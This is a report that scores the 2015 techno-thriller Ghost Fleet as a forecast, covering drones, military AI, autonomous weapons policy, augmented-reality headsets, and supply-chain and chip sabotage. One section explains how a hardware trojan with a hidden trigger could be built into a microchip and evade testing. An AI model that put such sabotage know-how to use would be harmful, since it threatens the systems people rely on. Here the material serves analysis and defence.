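# Ghost Fleet (2015) as a forecast of war between the United States and China

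## What the novel claims and how to score it

*Ghost Fleet: A Novel of the Next World War* is a techno-thriller by P. W. Singer and August Cole about a war in the 2020s in which China, with Russian help, attacks the United States in the Pacific. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published it in June 2015. Singer is a strategist at New America, a Washington think tank, who had already written nonfiction books on military robots and cyberwar. Cole covered the defence industry for the *Wall Street Journal* before moving to the Atlantic Council, another think tank, where he uses fiction to explore future wars. The book has nearly 400 endnotes. In *Intelligence in Public Media*, a review for the CIA's in-house journal, Stratford (2016) called this unusual for a novel. American military leaders recommended the book to their troops, and Singer and Cole have spent much of the decade since its publication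 pointing to news that seems to confirm it.

In the novel, a junta of businessmen and officers called the Directorate has replaced the Chinese Communist Party. A gas find in the Mariana Trench frees it from fear of American sanctions, and it strikes first. A laser in orbit disables US military satellites, and malicious code hidden in microchips cripples American weapons, including the F-35 fighter. The Directorate has also found a way to destroy America's nuclear missile submarines at sea. Chinese forces attack Pearl Harbor, container ships then unload tanks on Oahu, and China occupies Hawaii.

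Because its newest equipment is blind or broken, the United States falls back on the "ghost fleet", the Navy's nickname for the old warships it keeps in reserve. Survivors on Hawaii fight an insurgency with methods American troops learned from their enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan. The old ships, together with drones, hackers and a billionaire's private space raid, help win the islands back. There is no nuclear exchange, as Gizmodo noted before publication, and the war ends with the map of the Pacific roughly unchanged.

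### The rule of the real

Singer and Cole call this kind of writing useful fiction, by which they mean the kind of research that normally goes into a policy paper, told as a story so that busy officials will read it. Its main constraint is what they call the rule of the real. Every technology in the book had to be in operation already or at least in design, at what Singer calls "a prototype stage" in Anderson's *Useful Fiction* (2022). Each cyberattack had to use a method that someone had already used on a victim or demonstrated at a hacker convention. Some of the characters' lines are also real quotations.

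The rule was a little looser in some 2015 accounts. According to Defense One's *What Fiction Can Tell You About a Future War With China* (2015), every technology in the novel had reached at least the prototype stage. But the book's website reprints interviews from that summer, beginning with Vanguard's *Q & A about Ghost Fleet*, and in two of them Singer also allows technology still in research and development. The difference matters because a prototype shows that a technology can work, and many research projects never produce one.

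Neither author presented the war itself as a forecast. Singer told The Diplomat (2015) that a great-power war was something that "we hope, will not, happen", and he said elsewhere that a war between the United States and China was "by no means inevitable". The Small Wars Journal review *Ghost Fleet* (2015) opens with the authors' wish that people take the book as fiction and not as prediction.

P. W. Singer and August Cole wanted the novel to change policy. Before it was published, Singer had briefed the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and some 600 Navy officers on its lessons. He said the best outcome would be for the book to help prevent the war it describes. Discover's *Ghost Fleet's Fiction Aims to Shape Minds on Future Wars* compares the novel to Arthur Conan Doyle's 1914 story warning of a submarine campaign against Britain, which Germany began in earnest the following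 year.

A warning like *Ghost Fleet* isn't dishonest, but it is hard to score because its authors could take credit whether or not the war happens. If there is no war, they could say the book helped prevent it.

### How the authors keep score

By 2022 Singer was talking about the book differently. He told Anderson that he and Cole posted under the hashtag #ghostfleet "almost daily" whenever the news contained "something from the book that came true", such as supply-chain sabotage or a new Chinese space system. He described this as fun, and at times creepy.

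The fullest tally is in a joint interview from September 2025, *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*. Singer and Cole (2025) listed several "Ghost Fleet moments", their phrase for news events that resemble something in the novel: deepening military ties between China and Russia, the US Navy's retirement of its railgun programme, and a space-obsessed billionaire's entry into national security. The interviewer also asked which predictions had not developed as expected, and they named none. They did acknowledge that they had lacked room for information warfare and for political division inside America, but these are omissions rather than failed predictions. Cole returned to the question of how "right" his books are in April 2026, on a Marine Corps Association podcast, *The Power of Narrative with August Cole* (2026).

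Keeping score like this can't show what share of the novel's claims were hits, because nobody counted the claims at the start. Thirty hits would be impressive out of forty claims but poor out of four hundred. One busy programme can also supply a dozen posts. Hits were bound to be plentiful anyway, because the endnotes point to programmes with budgets, which produce a steady supply of contracts, tests and press releases whether or not the weapon ever works.

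The score also depends on what counts as a match. In the novel's second scene, which Bookreporter's *Ghost Fleet* reprints, a US Navy P-8 patrol plane buzzes a Chinese research ship above the Mariana Trench, in waters where America claims economic rights, and drops an underwater drone in its wake. Singer said in 2015 that a real P-8 had "literally lived out" this scene by flying over disputed waters near China. The only clear similarities are the type of aircraft and a dispute over the sea, and P-8s are built to patrol the sea. The novel's railgun is a working naval weapon, yet the authors count the real gun's cancellation as a match, and they would surely have counted its deployment too.

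Useful fiction has also become a business. Singer and Cole's company had signed 39 contracts by October 2022, and by 2025 they had worked with more than 60 partners, including every branch of the US military. A reputation for foresight is worth money to them. This doesn't make any single hit false, but it is a reason to score the novel by a method that could show it forecast badly.

### A procedure that allows for misses

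A fairer score takes six steps.

1. State the claim in one sentence that events could contradict. "Space will matter in the next war" is too vague to fail. "China disables American satellites with a laser in orbit" is specific enough.
2. Fix its date. The authors set their war in the 2020s, so a claim has until the end of 2029. (The Small Wars Journal reviewer put the story in the middle of the century, which would hand the authors another twenty years.)
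3. Record what was already true in June 2015. Only what changed afterwards can count in the novel's favour.
4. Score the technology at three levels. It exists if it works somewhere. It is in service if forces use it routinely. It has the effect if it does in war what it does in the novel.
5. Mark as not yet due any claim that events have not borne out but still could before the deadline.
6. Set apart anything that the book may itself have caused. Singer's favourite example is the US Navy's $3.6 billion programme of "ghost-fleet" ships, which he says came true because of the book. Perhaps so. But "ghost fleet" was Navy slang before it was a title, so the name alone proves little, and an event that a forecast brings about is evidence of influence, which is a different thing from foresight.

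Many of the novel's claims are also conditional, such as that American jets would fail if the two countries fought. Nobody can settle such claims directly unless the countries go to war, and other wars, especially the one in Ukraine, offer only partial evidence.

Taking the claims one at a time also exposes inconsistencies that are easy to miss when grading the plot as a whole. In a comment under the Small Wars Journal review, a reader signing as Warlock complained that the authors change the rules to suit the story. Warlock objected that their hackers can ruin manned aircraft but cannot touch drones, which run entirely on microprocessors and data links, and that an enemy able to hit aircraft carriers with precision cannot find a column of old ships. Separate entries for hacked jets and unhackable drones make the first of these inconsistencies hard to overlook.

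At the lowest level, "it exists", a hit is nearly worthless because, under the rule of the real, Singer and Cole included a technology only if somebody had already built it or started on it. Finding it in existence ten years later mostly confirms that they kept to their rule. The exceptions are technologies that were still only research in 2015, where a working version would be a modest success. One common way to score a correct forecast is by how unlikely the event looked beforehand. If its probability was *p*, the hit gives log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. A hit on something 98% likely gives about 0.03 bits, while a hit on something 25% likely gives 2 bits, nearly seventy times as much.

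Forecasters who want a single number usually compute a Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probabilities they stated and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the probability given to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 80% gets a penalty of 0.64, while one who gave it 10% gets 0.01.

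*Ghost Fleet* cannot be given a Brier score because it assigns no probabilities *pᵢ* to its claims. Giving every claim a probability of 1 would reduce the formula to the share of claims that failed, but it would penalize Singer and Cole for a certainty they expressly denied. Singer often cited a figure of 73% for how often war has followed the rise of a great power. That is a historical base rate with no deadline, and he cited it while denying that war was inevitable, so it can't serve as the probability of a war with China by 2029. The procedure can instead produce a list of verdicts, some of them still open.

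### One claim through every step: augmented-reality glasses

Young officers and enlisted troops on all sides in the novel wear "viz" glasses, which Gary Bearden, in The Diplomat's *Book Review* (2015), recognised as descendants of Google Glass, Google's early head-worn display. A checkable version of the claim is that by the end of 2029 American ground troops will routinely wear glasses that lay digital information over their view. This version is easier to fulfil than the original because it drops the Chinese and Russian troops. It is also easier to check because public auditors follow the American programme closely.

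Much of this was already true in 2015. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent about six years on a system called ULTRA-Vis, and Madrigal (2014), in *Why DARPA’s Augmented Reality Software Is Better Than Google Glass*, reported that it had succeeded. The prototype used channels etched into coated glass to carry light from a small projector to the eye. A Breaking Defense (2014) reporter who saw it found it "admittedly clunky". The military had also tried Google Glass itself. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force researchers test Google Glass for battlefield use* describes work on an app that would let rescue troops monitor several casualties at once with their hands free. Because the glasses existed before the novel, it gets no credit for the fact that they exist now.

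Such headsets are not yet in service. From 2018 the US Army developed one called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), with Microsoft as contractor. Soldiers who tested it complained of its weight and of nausea. In June 2026, *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the cost at an estimated $1.8 billion and found that three successive versions had delivered no operational capability. Nearly 10,000 headsets are going into storage. A tally of moments when events matched the novel could have counted the programme's launch, each new version and the production run as separate hits.

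The Army is trying again under a new name, Soldier Borne Mission Command. DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025) reported that Anduril, a defence technology company, got $159 million to build prototypes and a startup named Rivet got $195 million. Rivet's chief executive told Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, that the company had delivered its first 70. Anduril has made headsets in the low hundreds available for testing, but it still owns them and is changing the design, which it considers wrong for night use, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). The hardware has improved. Anduril says its whole display weighs about 110 grams, less than the projector alone weighed on ULTRA-Vis. The novel's hunch that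 such glasses would come from consumer technology also looks good, since Anduril worked on them with Meta and Oakley, both consumer brands.

At the third level, the effect in war, the evidence so far is unfavorable. The auditors' annual assessment, quoted by Army Times (2026), found that users considered IVAS less useful than the older equipment it was supposed to replace. Nobody has yet shown that such glasses help infantry fight better.

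The deadline for this claim has not passed. Anduril expects that a production award could come in fiscal 2028, which runs from October 2027 to September 2028. That would leave between fifteen and twenty-seven months to get the glasses to soldiers in quantity before the decade ends. This could happen but probably won't, given that eight years of IVAS and its successor have not produced a fielded headset.

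Ghost Fleet seems unlikely to have caused any of this. DARPA began ULTRA-Vis around 2008, about four years before Singer and Cole started writing, so the research mostly influenced the novel rather than the other way around.

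## Drones, autonomous weapons and military AI

Robots appear throughout *Ghost Fleet*. In a 2015 interview reprinted on the book's website, Singer said the novel documents more than 30 real robotics programmes. Four of its claims about drones and military AI are specific enough to score: cheap drones beat expensive weapons, robotic aircraft fly beside crewed jets, AI helps to run battles, and the pace of fighting turns people into supervisors.

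### Cheap drones against costly platforms

In the novel, Hawaii falls after a disguised attack in which container ships in Honolulu's harbour release missiles, mines and small drones against the American fleet and airfields. Peter Garretson, an Air Force officer who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, describes a lone Marine pilot in an F-35 trying to hold off tanks and a swarm of quadcopters. The National Interest's *Imagining World War III* (2015) noted that cheap drones often change the course of battles elsewhere in the novel too, while the most elaborate weapons have serious problems.

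Combatants were already using small drones in 2015. Singer pointed out that every side in the fighting in Iraq did so, including Islamic State. A Russian company had been marketing a cruise missile hidden in a shipping container since 2010. The novel therefore gets no credit for inventing either idea. But armies then used small drones mostly to scout nearby ground, and a forecast that they would destroy large numbers of tanks and aircraft could easily have been wrong.

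It didn't fail in Ukraine, although the most quoted figure depends on the translation. *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far* (Oliynyk, 2026) reports that the country's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in June 2026 that drones account for over 90% of enemy losses. UNITED24 Media (2026) translated the same statement as 90% of enemy *targets hit*, which is a weaker claim because a target can be an empty dugout.

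ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives the defence ministry's figure for Russian casualties from drones in June as 27,072. Euromaidan Press puts all Russian losses that month at about 39,300, which would make the drones' share roughly 69%. The true share could be higher, because the ministry counts only strikes it can verify on video. It could also be lower, because Ukrainian units earn points towards new equipment for verified hits, which gives them a reason to film a soldier whom artillery has already wounded.

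The novel's claim, though, is about costly platforms, not soldiers. Better evidence comes from Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, who estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that small drones caused 60–70% of the damage to Russian equipment. They also found that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, never reached their targets. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, puts the price of a drone at a few hundred dollars, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). If four in five fail, the cost for each one that arrives is five times that, which is still a small fraction of the price of a tank.

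The closest match to the Honolulu scene, with trucks in place of ships, came on 1 June 2025. Ukraine's security service had hidden 117 drones in wooden cabins on the backs of trucks, driven them deep into Russia and parked them near air bases. The cabin roofs opened and the drones flew out to attack the bombers. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, perhaps 10 of them beyond repair. Either way, cheap drones had destroyed strategic bombers thousands of kilometres from the front.

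Neither the raid nor most of the fighting in Ukraine involved a true swarm, in which drones coordinate and divide targets among themselves so that one person can direct many of them. Ukraine's president said the raid had used about as many operators as drones. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), the operators chose the targets and AI only assisted them. Ukrainian units have used self-coordinating groups, but usually of only a few drones. Reviewers and officials use "swarm" for any large number of drones, so a loose scorer could count every mass drone attack as a correct forecast of swarms, which are still mostly experimental.

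The United States has been slower. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger forces. After two years it had received hundreds. The Pentagon has since been reorganising. In July 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later officials were still setting deadlines to finalise it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

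The general claim therefore scores at both of the higher levels, which is the book's best result in this field. Armies use cheap drones routinely, and the effect on expensive ground equipment and parked aircraft is roughly what the novel describes. The narrower claim, that drones launched from container ships will attack American bases in Hawaii, is not yet due, but the raid on the bombers has made it much more plausible.

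### Robotic wingmen

Singer's example in 2015 was the X-47B, a tailless Navy drone that had landed on an aircraft carrier. He said the plan was for it to fly alongside crewed jets, and he wondered what the pilots would think. He and Cole had put that question to Navy and Air Force fighter pilots they sought out for the novel's dogfight. In Gizmodo's *How Ghost Fleet Nails The Perfect Vision of World War III*, Singer called the pilots' feelings about sharing the sky with drones "very conflicted".

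The X-47B drone flew with a crewed F/A-18 from the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* in August 2014, so the technology predated the book. In 2016 the Navy changed the plan for the drone's successor from an aircraft for scouting and striking targets to a refueling tanker. Singer had half expected something like this. He told Vanguard that, according to one of his contacts, crewed aircraft kept winning future funding over uncrewed ones, as much because of careers and culture as performance.

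The US Air Force revived the idea. Its two prototype drone wingmen, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. In a test that December, Boeing's Australian-built MQ-28 drone worked with crewed aircraft and destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. China displayed several uncrewed combat aircraft at its September 2025 parade, and two months later its air force released footage of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying with a J-20 fighter.

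It is too early to judge the forecast that drone wingmen will be in routine service, because the novel's deadline is the end of the decade. The US Air Force has said it wants its first wingmen in operation before then, and they look more likely to meet the deadline than the augmented-reality glasses because several designs already fly. A shot at a target drone in a test is weak evidence of how wingmen would perform in a dogfight with a Chinese pilot.

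### AI in battle management

Singer was asked in 2015 whether people should worry about Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He answered that military AI was really "decision aid software", which Army command posts and Navy bridges were already using. The novel looks at its growing role in battle management, which involves combining sensor data, ranking threats and proposing responses to a commander.

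The military use of AI to find targets has grown since Ghost Fleet was published in 2015. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The system combines feeds from satellites, drones and other sensors on a single map, marks possible targets and passes them to the units that could strike them. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users and a contract ceiling of about $1.3 billion, and NATO had bought a version.

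The US military has also used such software in combat. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said it had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. Tan writes that AI is already being used in the war with Iran to automate or advise on steps before and after a weapon fires.

Maven's effect is harder to score. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an Army corps using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. This is a large saving in labour, but it doesn't establish that the targets were correct or that hitting them brought any military gain. In both Iraq and Syria, the United States was also fighting opponents that could do little to corrupt its data. The claim is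 therefore scored as a clear hit for routine service and a partial hit for effect.

Singer's framing has also held up well, though a decision aid that proposes targets faster than anyone can check them may leave the formal decision with a person who in practice only agrees. *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chain of software from sensor to shot should count as a weapon system in its own right. If that is correct, the distinction between a decision aid and an autonomous weapon is less clear than it seemed in 2015.

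### People out of the loop

The military describes a fight as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Singer told Vanguard that the time this cycle takes was shrinking almost to nothing. In cyber conflict, he said, "the human role is moved into a managerial one". He saw the same shift in air defence, where 30 countries already had systems that automatically shot down incoming rockets or mortar rounds.

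Because those systems existed, the claim is worth scoring only if it goes beyond them. A fair version is that by the end of 2029, forces will routinely attack, as well as defend themselves, with weapons that select and engage targets while people only supervise.

American policy on autonomous weapons has changed less than the debate about it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. As Lawfare explains, the directive sets out when a weapon needs additional review. It does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people thought it did. Two months before the novel appeared, Gubrud (2015) objected that weapons classed as *semi*-autonomous, including some meant to kill people, escape the directive's extra certification. By 2019 no weapon had been required to go through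 the additional review, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Tan gives a case that any new text will have to handle. A brigade sends drones against a formation of enemy tanks that it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The question is whether the drones may hunt them one by one, since a commander approved an attack on the formation but nobody has looked at the individual vehicles the drones would now be choosing.

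There is little documented use of autonomous weapons in battle. Tan's examples are the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone used in Libya, and Russia's V2U, which can search for targets with onboard AI. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had set such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not establish that one had killed anybody in that mode. Tan found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no outright official denial. At least one American project, an armed jet ski called Whiplash, could eventually become such a weapon.

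In most drone attacks in Ukraine, a person stays in the loop, watching the video until impact. Where software has taken over the last stretch of the flight, the main reason has been jamming, because a drone that loses its radio link must either finish the attack by itself or crash. A former Pentagon official, whose office rewrote the directive, also wrote in War on the Rocks that electronic warfare against remotely piloted weapons made AI-enabled ones necessary. Singer's argument was about speed, which explains automatic air defence but explains less about attack drones. Trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone also solves the jamming problem, and it keeps the pilot in charge.

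Offensive autonomous weapons probably exist, which is a modest success for the novel. No one has shown that they are in routine service, and the claim remains open until the end of 2029.

The sharpest dispute over the question so far began in early 2026, when the Pentagon decided that its contracts must allow "any lawful use" of suppliers' AI models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to drop safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive action. A federal appeals court upheld a designation by two votes to one in September, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's "Supply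 Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). The dispute suggests that the Pentagon wants the option of using AI models in fully autonomous weapons, but it concerns only what uses are permitted, so it isn't evidence that more such weapons are in use.

### The language models it missed

The book's biggest miss on AI is the general-purpose language model, such as Claude, which can summarise intelligence, write code and operate other software on request. Nothing in Singer's 2015 accounts of the novel's technology resembles one. By 2026 the White House was telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff without delay, and Scale AI, a company that works with the Pentagon, was promoting what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

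The rule of the real made this miss almost unavoidable, because researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, two years after the novel. A book that follows the rule leaves out later inventions, which can matter most over a ten-year horizon.

The novel is also more optimistic about the technology industry, with Silicon Valley rallying to the nation's defence. But the fictional companies are reacting to the occupation of Hawaii, while Anthropic's dispute began over contract terms. Singer saw that the industry's cooperation was an open question and asked in 2015 how Silicon Valley would respond to a major war, although the plot settles the question conveniently.

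### Does the technology work like magic?

In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, Air Force colonel Mark Jacobsen compares *Ghost Fleet* with two later novels about a war between the United States and China, *2034* and *White Sun War*. He writes that emerging technology, above all cyber and autonomy, has "a magical quality" in all three, and that this is deeply misleading. He applies the harsher phrase "autonomy magic" to *White Sun War*, whose systems he says far surpass what real ones will manage in the near future.

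Singer and Cole complained in 2025 that an unnamed American military professor had taken them for techno-optimists, when they had tried to show what happens to people who trust technology too much. The plot partly supports them, since the F-35 fails when its pilot needs it most. Brent Ziarnick, another Air Force reviewer, did not much admire the book but thought it handled combat robots as one would expect of a national expert.

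Jacobsen's charge is weakest on what drones can achieve. Ukraine's raid on the bombers would have forced anyone who called the Honolulu scene magical in 2015 to reconsider. The charge is much stronger on friction, the accumulation of small failures that makes everything in war harder than planned. In Garretson's summary of the opening attack, all communication is jammed while the small drones fly out to destroy the fleet, whereas in Ukraine jamming constantly brings down drones, including those of the side doing the jamming. The novel's drones also seem immune to hackers, as Warlock complained. *Ghost Fleet* is much more sceptical of the weapons America had already bought than of the ones that replace them.

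In the same 2025 interview, the authors extended their scepticism to AI, comparing its enthusiasts to those who promised a revolution in military affairs in the 1990s and mocking the notion of "lifting the fog of war". They argued that such promises overlook flaws in the data and opponents who are working out how to exploit those flaws.

Even ordinary fog can hamper drones. According to *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026), Russian troops attacked under fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk on 13 November 2026, and the number of Russian troops that Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting fell to 437, from 688 the day before. One day is weak evidence, and fog blocking a camera is a simpler problem than errors of judgment by an AI model. But the attackers exploited a weakness in the world's most heavily used drone force without needing any technology.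 The warning seems sound, but it is so general that almost any failure of military AI would confirm it, so it deserves no credit as a forecast.

### The Navy's own Ghost Fleet

In his 2022 interview with Anderson, Singer claimed that the novel brought about the Navy's ghost-fleet ship programme and joked that the Navy had paid nothing for the naming rights.

A few years after the novel appeared, the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office started Ghost Fleet Overlord, a programme that converted commercial vessels to sail without a crew. In 2020 one of them, *Ranger*, travelled about 4,700 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, almost all of it under autonomous control. The Navy took over the ships in 2022.

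The uncrewed ships in the Pentagon's Ghost Fleet Overlord programme have little in common with the novel's old warships, which carry crews. Work on large uncrewed ships also began before the book was published. DARPA started the project that produced *Sea Hunter*, a crewless submarine tracker, in 2010. The novel could have supplied the programme's name, and Singer's briefings to hundreds of naval officers may have made some of them keener on robotic ships. But Singer's word is the only evidence that the book influenced the programme, and his joke about naming rights suggests that he mostly meant the name. This report therefore counts the programme only as a possible case of the novel's influence.

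## Sabotaged chips, cyberattacks and strikes on satellites

China begins the war by attacking the chips inside American weapons, the networks that connect commanders, and the satellites that the weapons and networks rely on. The Directorate's drones operate more easily over Hawaii because much of America's electronic equipment has already stopped working.

### How the hardware hack works

A hardware hack is sabotage built into a microchip during design or manufacture and triggered later. Singer told The American Conservative in a 2015 interview that the victims of such a hack would not know about the flaw until it activated. In the novel, the flaw activates when the F-35 is already fighting. Research on real chips shows how each step could work.

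First, someone has to add the flaw to the chip. Designers buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies, a factory makes the chip, and other companies package, test and ship it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) identifies design and manufacture as the most likely points for tampering with the hardware itself. Parts can then change hands many times before they are installed. *Our Annapurna* (Bernstein, 2017), a presentation by a DARPA manager, traced one F-35 component that changed hands 15 times before its final installation.

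A circuit added to sabotage a chip can be tiny. In Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008), Dean Collins of DARPA said an extra 1,000 transistors would probably go unnoticed in a chip with a billion. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) cites an experiment in which researchers gained complete access to a computer by adding 1,341 logic gates to a chip that had nearly 1.8 million.

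The circuit also needs a trigger. Collins (2007), in *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, gave a simple example. A comparator checks each number passing through the chip against a stored value, in this case 234. When the two match, the trigger T switches from 0 to 1 and an extra gate reverses a control signal, WE:

WE* = WE XOR T

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match, so as long as T is 0, the altered signal WE* is identical to the original and the chip works normally. WE usually stands for "write enable", the signal that lets a memory store data. When 234 arrives, the chip would therefore store data it shouldn't or fail to store data it should.

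The flaw passes inspection because a tester would have to feed in 234 to see anything wrong, and a real saboteur would choose a longer number. If the trigger were a 64-bit value, a machine trying a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all. According to DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008), commercial design tools check that a chip does everything in its specification, but generally not that it does nothing else. Inspectors can strip a chip layer by layer and compare it with the design, but this destroys the chip and leaves the others unchecked. Factories also adjust the layout for manufacturing, which complicates the comparison.

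The last step, setting off the flaw in combat, is the hardest to believe. The saboteur has to get the secret value into the aircraft, perhaps through a radio signal it is built to receive, or rely on a timer. He also has to know years in advance which chips will end up in which part of the plane. Many military chips are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory can't be sure what any part of the chip will do. Making such a chip stop would be easier than making it misbehave in a useful way, though stopping it would be enough for the novel's plot.

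Villasenor (2016), an electrical engineer writing for the Brookings Institution, judged hardware attacks harder to carry out than software attacks, because far fewer people have the skills and access, but also harder to defend against, because replacing bad chips is slow and expensive. Bernstein was more sceptical that hardware attacks should be a priority. He estimated that designing a high-performance processor takes 1,000 person-years of work and that a recent supply-chain exploit took under 1.2, and urged colleagues to stop chasing "low probability exploits" and consider the resources an attack requires. An enemy would probably choose an easier method if one were available.

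### The 78% figure

An interviewer for The American Conservative asked Singer about jets in which 78% of the microchips come from "the people you might end up fighting". Singer replied that this was the exact number for the F-35 and that the novel cites a DARPA presentation for it.

He didn't name the presentation. Neither Collins's 2007 slides nor DARPA's 2008 paper contains the number, or any figure for the F-35. They describe how much chip production had moved out of the United States. According to the 2008 paper, most chips in complex military systems, and almost all FPGAs, were made "off-shore". The 2007 slides list Taiwan, China, Singapore, Korea and Japan as the places where production was going. DARPA (2014) named the same five in a statement the year before the novel came out.

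Four of those five are unlikely to be enemies of the United States. Taiwan's TSMC makes chips for the F-35A, according to Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors*. Most likely, 78% was the share of chips made abroad, and "abroad" became "China" between the slide and the interview. The two are easy to confuse in figures like these. *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on evading tests for sabotaged chips, cites a Pentagon finding that 88% of microelectronics fabrication takes place overseas, which also covers more than China.

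The difference matters for the plot because the Directorate could order a factory in China to sabotage a chip, but in Taiwan it would need spies inside the company. A war near Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, which would seriously disrupt F-35 production but would not disable the aircraft already flying. Unless the original slide is found and shows otherwise, the 78% figure shouldn't be used as evidence of Chinese control over the aircraft.

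### Chinese parts in American weapons

The broader claim, that American weapons depend on Chinese suppliers, is much better supported. In August 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s after Honeywell reported concerns about a magnet in a key engine component it makes. Defense News' *Fake parts* (2022) reports that a subcontractor had for years used magnets containing raw material from China, in breach of procurement rules. *Use of Chinese Material in F-35 Highlights Pentagon's Complexity Problem*, a commentary from the Washington watchdog POGO, identifies the material as an alloy of cobalt and samarium, a rare earth. The Pentagon decided the alloy posed no danger to the aircraft and let deliveries resume in October under a waiver.

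A magnet contains no circuits, so nobody can hack it. The case is evidence of dependence and of poor oversight, since the warning came from a contractor. It also shows that one small part can hold up a whole jet. According to Asia Times, the lubrication pump requires the magnet, Honeywell can't finish its turbomachine without the pump, and Lockheed Martin can't assemble the jet without the turbomachine.

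Reuters reported in January 2014, more than a year before the novel came out, that the Pentagon was granting waivers for Chinese magnets in the F-35. *Ghost Fleet* therefore deserves little credit for predicting that American weapons would depend on Chinese parts.

After 2015, China began to use its control over the supply of rare earths. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, Beijing started requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including samarium, and for magnets containing them. In October it announced wider controls, under which it would generally refuse licences for foreign military use, but it suspended those for a year after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met at the end of the month. The April rules stayed in force. The Diplomat (2022) reports that each F-35 needs about 417 kilograms of rare earths and that China accounts for over 85% of world supply.

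American officials still have trouble tracing where the parts come from. The Washington Times (2025) quotes a Government Accountability Office report from that July, which found that global supply chains had made risky sources harder for the Pentagon to identify, especially at the lower levels that provide materials and small electronic components. Defense Daily's *Greater Effort Needed to Curtail U.S. Dependence on Chinese Microelectronics* cites an estimate by Govini, a data company, that 9% of top-tier defence subcontractors had Chinese-sourced components in their supply chains. This figure can't be compared with the 78% because it counts companies rather than chips.

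The novel was right about supply dependence, but this is a modest success because most of that dependence was on record before publication. Singer mentioned in 2015 that an enemy might cut off the supply, but he treated sabotage as the more interesting danger. Of the two, only a cutoff has happened so far.

### Has anyone sabotaged the chips?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which an enemy sabotaged a chip in an American weapon. This is limited evidence against the forecast, because a good hardware hack stays hidden until a war and the government would have reasons to keep a discovery secret. The idea was also familiar well before 2015. Defense Industry Daily reports that the Defense Science Board warned about overseas chip production in 2005, and by 2008 DARPA had a team making altered chips to test its detection methods.

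News about counterfeit parts is easily mistaken for evidence of the sabotage that *Ghost Fleet* predicts. *Trusted Sources, Supply Challenges and Solutions* (Pope, 2010), a Pentagon briefing, distinguishes tampering, done for espionage or sabotage, from counterfeiting, done for money. A fake chip can fail in flight and kill a pilot even if the trader who sold it was only passing off relabelled scrap for profit. The briefing cites a Commerce Department survey that found 3,868 incidents of counterfeit electronics in 2005 and an estimated 9,356 in 2008.

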